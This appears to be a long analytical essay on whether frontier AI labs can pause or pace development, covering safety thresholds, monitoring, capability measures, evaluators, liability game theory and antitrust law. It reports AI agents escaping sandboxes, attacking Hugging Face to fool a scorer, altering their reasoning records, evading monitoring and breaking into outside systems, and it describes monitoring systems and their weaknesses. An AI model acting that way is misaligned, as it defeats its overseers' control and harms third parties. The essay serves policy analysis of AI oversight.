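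It is less clear whether the announcement triggered the appendix's promises to delay. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. If a model that meets the threshold is imminent, Anthropic would have to delay in two cases. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI has reported rapid progress in its own research. The second is if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. That evidence would also be hard to find, since OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

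The same announcement would have mattered more under the 2025 policy. That version also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with its own list of required safeguards. Anthropic would have had to put those safeguards in place or, until it could, at least reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Letting expectations count was still a good idea because, as Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over, so a company that waits for proof will decide too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

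### Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might meet the company's own threshold for Critical cyber capabilities. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model on 3 September.

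That description matches one of the framework's two definitions of Critical cyber ability. The other covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. One successful break-in proves that a model is capable of it, but 300 failed attempts may only mean that the model lacked time or the right tools. This makes "stop if shown unsafe" the more practical rule and "stop unless shown safe" the more cautious one.

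The halt clause applied as soon as OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and it allowed development to resume once OpenAI specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI slowed some of its work in August and set out new requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), including stricter isolation from the internet and more monitoring. If those requirements count as good enough safeguards, OpenAI could have satisfied the clause before the release.

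Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the safeguards were good enough. In August, the company also announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that the framework mostly dates back to 2023. Anthropic had adjusted its research threshold in July, four months before meeting it. Under the change, the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

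Both companies had reasonable grounds for these changes, since they know more now than when they wrote the rules. But a company that can rewrite a rule just as it becomes restrictive is a poor judge of its own compliance.

### Monitorability

OpenAI wants the first threshold in the shared limits it proposed in November to depend on monitorability, which is how reliably people, or AI systems working for them, can tell what a model is doing from its actions, written reasoning and internal activity. This is a sensible choice because a lab that cannot tell what its models are doing will struggle to enforce any other safeguard.

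OpenAI's new monitoring system shows what such a rule could look like. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

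This is "stop unless shown safe" on a small scale, and it is better designed than most of the chief executives' pledges. OpenAI has named the trigger, the deadline and the people who have to act. A similar rule for a whole company would be harder to write, because delaying one experiment by a few hours is much easier to accept than delaying a new model by months.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra outperforms earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. Sam Manning of GovAI said the agents in the July incident had tried to modify the records of their reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway and proposed its monitorability threshold almost three months later. It has not specified how much worse monitoring would have to get before a lab should stop.

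### Perplexity and Kaplan's reply

Labs would also need a measure of how capable their models are. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). To calculate it, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability the model assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. The average of −ln(probability) is the loss, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

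The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and the models began solving open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among, therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Since such a small drop accompanied such a large gain in ability, labs would have to set and measure any limit very precisely.

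Labs can calculate the measure before the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks, so a limit could apply early. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called it a good candidate for one of the measures the field needs and thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores despite the real downside for the company.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He called the loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit, because labs could easily game it, it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, and it misses much of what makes models capable. For example, the Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss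 of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from later training, which the loss does not measure.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading labs, a year under a perplexity cap would bring about as much progress as six months without one. Progress would probably be faster than that, because labs would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

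Kaplan warns that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". The July attack shows the danger, since the agents carried it out mainly to fool a scorer. A badly designed limit could therefore slow AI down and also make it less safe. Halving the speed of progress would still be a larger slowdown than anything Anthropic has tried on its own, so it is probably better to add a limit on later training than to drop the one on perplexity.

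Labs also cannot currently compare their scores, because each measures the loss on its own private code. An outside body could keep a secret set of texts and test every lab's models on it. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which suggests that the choice of text may not matter much. But even a perfect measure of capability would not show that a model is safe, so someone would still have to judge the labs' safeguards.

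### Evaluators and auditors

Embedded evaluators are the labs' main answer to the charge that they judge themselves. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. An evaluator with employee-like access could see how a lab uses its models internally, including versions without safeguards, and notice if the lab changed its tests or ignored a warning.

METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn shows both the value and the limits of such access. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR saw extensive private data and found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company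 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is hard to dismiss, because rivals may be able to learn how to automate research from the best evidence that a lab has done it. With the evidence redacted, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is better but not the same as seeing the evidence. Access does not settle every dispute either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.

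Evaluators also have no power to stop anything. Anthropic's policy envisages a stronger role for third parties across the industry, in which they would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, called for stronger public institutions that would test models before release and support independent assessments. Both companies accept outside judges in principle, but their current policies leave the final decision to their own leaders.

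Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. He and Huang both want outside auditors too. A narrow audit would check only whether a company follows its own procedures, so it could approve a lab that faithfully followed a weak policy. Anthropic already commissions a review of this kind about once a year, and its policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from that review. To judge whether a model was safe enough to keep developing, an auditor would need a common definition of "safe enough" and access to the experiments themselves.

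## Whether one company can stop alone

A lab that concluded its models were too dangerous would have to stop while its rivals carried on. Huang thinks any lab can do this, because its chief executive decides what it builds and sells. The labs say competition makes it very hard. If they are right, a company could pledge in good faith to stop and then be unable to because of competition.

### What the employees' letter claims

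The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives the clearest account of the labs' side of the argument. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can learn to understand or control it. The world may therefore "need the option to buy time". But each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress, and nobody has the tools to pace all of them together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

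The 1,134 AI staff who appealed to the US did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) made clear in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. But ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out and more than 1,300 by the time Klein raised it with Huang in September. The signatories' positions matter more than their number. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and the head of AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

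Huang's reply, that nobody is making the labs ship anything untested, is much fairer to the chief executives who signed than to the other thousand or so signatories. When Amodei signs, he is describing pressure on himself, and he is one of the few people who could choose to resist it, whereas a junior researcher's signature is evidence about a decision that somebody else makes.

The signatories, however, wrote of pressure and did not say that slowing alone was impossible. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally". Both statements are about willingness, while Huang's answer is about power. Huang is right that the labs have the power to stop, and the signatories are right that a lab that stops alone will lose ground to its competitors. They disagree about whether carrying on would be worse than that loss.

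### Two labs and a liability

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when a lab would choose to stop. Two labs each decide whether to stop or continue. If both stop, each gets 3, because they avoid a dangerous race and neither loses ground. If both continue, each gets 2. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Any lab that continues also faces an expected liability, which reduces its payoff by L. L is the chance that the lab's work causes harm multiplied by the loss that harm would cause the lab, in the same units as the other numbers.

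| | The other lab stops | The other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab stops | 3 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If the other lab stops, continuing pays only when 4 − L is more than 3, so L must be below 1. If the other lab continues, stopping pays only when 2 − L is less than 0, so L must be above 2. The size of L therefore decides what happens:

| Expected liability | What a lab does | What could bring about a stop |
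|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Continues, whatever the other does | Only enforcement from outside |
| Between 1 and 2 | Whatever it expects the other to do | A pledge to stop if the other stops |
| Above 2 | Stops, whatever the other does | Nothing more is necessary |

Suppose L is 0.5. Both labs continue and get 1.5 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Promises don't help, because a lab that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own. A government could fine any lab that continued. A fine of more than 0.5 would bring L plus the fine above 1, and each lab would then do better to keep a mutual pledge as long as the other did. A fine of more than 1.5 would make each lab stop whatever the other did.

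Huang assumes that L is above 2, while the letter makes more sense if L is below 2.

In the middle range, a lab also has to trust its rival. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability q, it can expect 3q from stopping and 2 + 2q − L from continuing, so stopping is better when q is greater than 2 − L. With L at 1.5, the lab needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will stop, and with L at 1.2, more than 80% sure. Extra rivals make this harder, because even if three competitors are each independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all three do is only about 73%.

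Anthropic has made an offer in the middle range. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a June essay in which the company says "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is in the same range but does not include such checks.

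In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators don't change the payoffs much, but they could make each lab more confident that the others have stopped. In the middle range, that confidence may be all a lab needs to stop too.

### Evidence about the liability

Nobody can measure L directly. Huang told Klein that "the liability's incredible", but he was describing a lab that knows its model will get out and damage the world. Most labs believe they face a small chance of a large disaster, so their expected liability is much lower. It also stops growing once the damage exceeds what they can pay.

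The incidents so far have probably not raised it much. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) lists several besides the attack on Hugging Face. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during security tests, using guessed passwords and exposed credentials, though Google says Gemini did no damage. A Meta model got into an outside service while a security firm was testing the model. The labs involved kept developing models. They can easily pay for harm on this scale, so these cases are weak evidence of what a court would do after a catastrophe, but executives will probably still base their expectations on them.

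The labs' behaviour is also some evidence about L. If they thought L was above 2, each would have stopped by now without a letter. Anthropic's offer suggests that it thinks its own L is above 1, because otherwise it would do better to continue after the others had stopped. This evidence is weaker, since Anthropic gives up nothing until somebody accepts the offer. Huang could also reasonably say that the labs' behaviour shows only how large they think the liability is, and that they may be wrong.

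L can include more than money. An executive who fears prison, or who simply doesn't want to hurt anyone, will stop sooner than one who thinks only of what the company would have to pay. Huang's advice about existing law, to "apply it", would also raise L if prosecutors and courts followed it. That would give labs more reason to stop alone, even if he is wrong that they already have enough.

### How quickly rivals would fill the gap

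The 0 for a lab that stops alone is too low, because the lab would keep its customers for a while and could start again later. If stopping alone left it with 0.8, for example, the lab would do better to stop once L is above 1.2 instead of 2. Huang is closer to being right if rivals need longer to catch up.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks about 35% as long as the leader's. The table shows how that figure changes if the leader stops and its rival continues at the same rate, with a three-month lead for comparison.

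| How long the leader stops | Rival's task length compared with the leader's, six-month lead | The same, three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 35% | 59% |
| 1 month | 42% | 71% |
| 3 months | 59% | 100% |
| 6 months | 100% | 168% |
| 12 months | 283% | 476% |

A leader can therefore stop for a month and still be ahead. After a year, its rival's models could handle tasks three to five times as long. This fits labs' behavior, since they have unilaterally delayed work for weeks but not for years. The table probably overstates the leader's loss slightly, because a rival that learns from the leader's models would slow down once there were no new ones to learn from. But developers cannot recall models that anyone can download, so people could keep improving those even if every frontier lab stopped.

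Task length is also a narrow measure of a lab's lead, which depends partly on chips, staff and customers. Some would last through a pause better than others. Customers can switch to another model in an afternoon. Researchers might leave too, although some would probably prefer to work for a company that had stopped for safety reasons.

American rivals matter more to a lab than Chinese ones, because they are closer behind and sell to the same customers. The incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta indicate that if OpenAI had closed in July, at least three other companies would still have had models able to break into other organisations' systems. Those models may have been less capable than OpenAI's prototype, but closing OpenAI would not have removed the danger for long.

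Anthropic made a similar point in its June essay, writing that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it thinks the world needs. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This is a good objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to stopping an experiment that is dangerous in itself, because a lab that avoids causing a disaster has done some good even if a rival later causes one.

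Felstead thinks the 2023 letter failed because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That may be true of some labs, but Amodei saw little use in a pause then, so he would presumably have carried on even if he had trusted the other labs to pause. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence that a lab could not stop if it wanted to.

### Why the labs may not simply agree

American law makes it difficult for two labs to agree that each will stop if the other does. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But a few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

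Agreements to limit output are one of those kinds. Felstead argues that a joint pause would look very much like one, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products. A lab that pauses alone, as Huang recommends, runs little legal risk, because a violation requires an agreement. But the law may prohibit the joint pause that the labs say would work.

The labs could ask a court to apply the rule of reason, and there is some precedent for this. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright. It weighed the justifications anyway, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, but still struck the restriction down.

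Safety might not count as a justification even then. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field.

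The labs' argument is stronger than the engineers', because an AI disaster could hurt millions of people who never bought anything from the company responsible. Felstead accepts that a court might therefore be more generous to the labs. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled, and they would be thinking of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to act.

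The risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. There are several ways to run such a scheme, and Felstead adds the option of a law.

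| Form of the pause | What holds the labs to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | The contracts | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still limits what the others produce |
| The labs sign an agreement with one another | The agreement and its penalties | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
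| A law makes labs stop at a set threshold | The government | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

For a private pause to be effective, labs need to notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but a plaintiff could present all of that in court as evidence of an agreement. Embedded evaluators avoid much of this problem if each lab admits them on its own, as Anthropic did, and no evaluator can trigger a pause at a rival lab.

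Antitrust law also changes the payoffs in the illustration. Suppose each lab expects to lose A to lawsuits if both stop together, so that each gets 3 − A instead of 3. A mutual pledge can then hold only if L is above 1 + A. With L at 1.5 and A at 0.25, a lab needs to be about 67% sure that its rival will stop, up from 50% when A is zero. If A reaches 0.5, a lab has no reason to prefer stopping even if it is certain that its rival will stop. The risk of lawsuits can therefore prevent a pause that both labs want, even if no court ever rules on one.

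### The class action of 18 September

The lawsuits Felstead warned about in June began within three months. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say subscribers will get less for their money because the companies agreed to slow down.

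They date most of the agreement to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in public. They argue that consumers lose when the main rivals in AI agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. According to TechSpot, they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons.

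That distinction is close to Huang's position, though the plaintiffs are much more worried about AI than he is. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They want public institutions to make the decision, which is reasonable even if one doubts that subscribers have lost anything.

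The companies publicly describe slower development as a safety measure, which may not be a sufficient defence after the engineers' case. A better defence would be that they never made an agreement, since neither Altman nor Musk accepted a limit on his company's speed. Amodei's essay also treated limits on the rate of progress as a later step that would need government support, which suggests that no such limits existed when he wrote it. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just that competitors behaved alike.

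The employees' letter could help the plaintiffs do so, and TechSpot reports that their complaint cites the letter's line about competitive pressure. If a lab loses by slowing alone, a lab that slows has probably had some assurance that its rivals will too. In the illustration, labs that stop when L is below 2 must be relying on each other, but if L is above 2, each could have decided independently. Huang's theory that any lab can stop alone would therefore be useful to the companies in court. Their own account of the race could hurt them, and so could Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing would give the labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

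The plaintiffs would still have to show harm, which looks difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models soon after the alleged agreement, and nobody knows how good those models would have been without it. But the possible damages are large enough to worry a company. If a court found that a slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $5 a month for a year, the harm would be $600 million, and the damages would be tripled to $1.8 billion.

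The companies had not responded to a request for comment by the day after the filing. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, was still at an early stage on 3 October, and no court had certified a class, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Certification would let the four subscribers sue on behalf of all the others. Without it, they could claim only their own losses, which are presumably tiny.

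### The waiver and the government's answer

Amodei had expected this kind of trouble. In his September essay, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between labs "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman supported federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

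Altman and Amodei may have had different measures in mind. Altman is right that a lab can admit evaluators or improve its sandbox without asking anyone, but it cannot safely negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development. Amodei's waiver, as he worded it, might not cover such a limit, because it would protect conversations, and his plan also calls for labs to accept limits on their progress. In that case, he would need a broader exemption or a law that set the limits directly.

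The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can promise not to sue, but that promise would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Only a waiver from Congress could protect the labs from all of them.

Congress did not seem eager to grant an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but proposes a way to structure talks on AI safety in the meantime. Felstead is more sympathetic to the labs but also opposes a general exemption. He wants a narrow one, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

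President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy and asked why the companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he said he would set up an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. Huamani reports that Republicans mostly sided with him, while several Democratic leaders and candidates wanted sweeping regulation.

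If Hawley's and Trump's refusals both stand, the labs would have neither an exemption that lets them safely agree to stop nor regulation that forces them to stop together. Each lab would have to stop alone or carry on, which Huang says has always been their choice.

Other parts of the government have been slightly more open to cooperation between labs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint public inquiry this year into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. New guidelines could explain when a pause would come under the rule of reason. They would not settle the matter in court, but a lab's lawyers could use them. If the White House Accord brings in outside evaluators, it could also help the labs trust one another without restricting what any of them produces.

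## When companies have in fact paused or delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped part of their work in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI paused training twice after agents got out of their test environments, and Anthropic put off training its next model although nothing in particular had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's pause after the July break-in

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research cluster wherever they might execute code, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this two-week pause to late July, so it had probably ended before OpenAI told the public about it on 18 August.

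By then OpenAI was planning a longer slowdown. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs and tests continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributes these measures to the break-in and to tests suggesting that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI made all these decisions itself, and it released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

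The safeguards may be a bigger burden on OpenAI than the two-week slowdown was. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели*, that monitoring requires 20% more computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would have 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its computing power left for the models themselves. Losing the other 17% for a year would be like stopping for two months. In practice OpenAI can buy more chips, so it probably loses money instead of time, and the 20% figure applies only to the models it monitors this closely.

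### The September pause

OpenAI's repairs held for about a month. On Sunday 20 September, an agent being tested on searching for information got around the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was much less serious than the July attack, but Kahn notes that it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements. Transluce, an AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

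OpenAI disclosed the escape on Friday 25 September. Two days earlier, the New York Times had published Huang's interview, and Altman had told the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down again, which it did almost immediately.

This time OpenAI stopped the training, testing and internal use of its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The halt was broader than August's, when smaller runs and tests had continued. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after another disclosure that Friday, but an employee posted that the models' work "remains stopped", which suggests an earlier start. The halt ended on 1 October, so it lasted between six and eleven days.

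OpenAI would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find their weak points. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and that OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. The red-teaming also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software relies on, so the pause benefited people outside OpenAI too.

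This was a sensible condition, because a lab that fixes only the weakness an agent has just used doesn't learn about the next one. But OpenAI designed, ran and marked the test itself, and it did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after the fact. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

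The condition also covered only containment. OpenAI restarted training because it had strengthened the sandbox, without having to show that its agents would no longer look for a way out. It seems aware of this limitation, since it said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Even so, the September pause is close to what Huang's robotaxi rule would require, because OpenAI kept its most capable models switched off until it thought it had solved the problem.

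### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to align the next model better and to tighten the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

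This delay is closer to what supporters of a moratorium want than either of OpenAI's pauses, because no accident prompted it. Anthropic is holding back a model that does not exist yet until its safeguards are better, but Anthropic also decides when they are good enough.

People disagree about whether six weeks is a long time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a full six-week stop would use up almost half of it. Lifland's group estimated that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

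The two figures measure different things. Anthropic will start training its next model six weeks late, but its researchers continue to improve their methods in the meantime, so the run will probably go better when it starts. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, six weeks without progress would leave Anthropic's models handling tasks 79% as long as they otherwise could. A setback of two or three days would leave them at 98% or 99%. The true setback is probably much closer to Lifland's figure.

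Lifland's estimate covers only the postponed run, and Anthropic's staff changes could matter more. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The reassignments slow capability work for as long as they last, and the safety work these people do should continue to help after the delay is over.

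The delay has not visibly cost Anthropic money so far. The company's current models stayed on sale, and eleven days before the announcement it had completed the largest stock market listing on record, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If it does so again with this delay, the loss will appear later, when customers compare its next model with its rivals' models.

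### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving later models. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and it gives staff time to learn how a model behaves before they rely on it to build its successor. Amodei calls the delay an experiment and says it may grow longer. Landymore reports that Amodei acknowledged it was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for.

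A 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work they do during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they lose about 2.3 days. If it would make research twice as fast, they lose 7 days.

The wait therefore has the most effect when it is most needed, because the more a new model speeds up research, the more a lab gives up by waiting. That also makes the wait more tempting to abandon. Anthropic has made no lasting commitment to the rule, and a rival without such a rule would get the full benefit of its own new models straight away. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models to self-improvement on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the wait.

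### Models held back from the public

Labs have held back releases for much longer than they have paused training. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it feared that people would misuse the largest version. The delay did OpenAI little harm, because GPT-2 had no paying customers and the company carried on with its research.

Anthropic's current restriction is more costly. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up. It is waiting for better misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The pause has already delayed some launches and has no fixed end. Anthropic presumably loses the income from those launches, but it can still train and use the models itself.

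The main weakness of holding back a release as a safety measure is that the company can still use the model internally. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. The debate is partly about whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and keep them for internal use.

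Withholding the models from release would keep them away from criminals, but it would do little about dangers that arise inside a lab, such as the July attack. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

A lab that stops releasing its best models also becomes harder to judge from outside. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a blog post written with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, saw Amodei's September essay as a sign of how far publicly available models lag behind those inside the labs. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem open for more than 150 years. A company that can get such results from an unreleased model loses less by withholding it.

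### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. Vonk mentions that Fable 5 was pulled. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

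The withdrawal differed from the voluntary pauses in almost every way. Anthropic did not have to admit that anything was wrong, and someone outside the company decided that the models should be withdrawn and, presumably, that they could return. Customers lost products they were already using. The order applied to models on the market, so it would not have covered an internal prototype like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face a week after the withdrawal ended.

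It also didn't slow Anthropic down for long. Vonk was using the successor, Fable 5.1, by 12 September, about ten weeks after the models came back.

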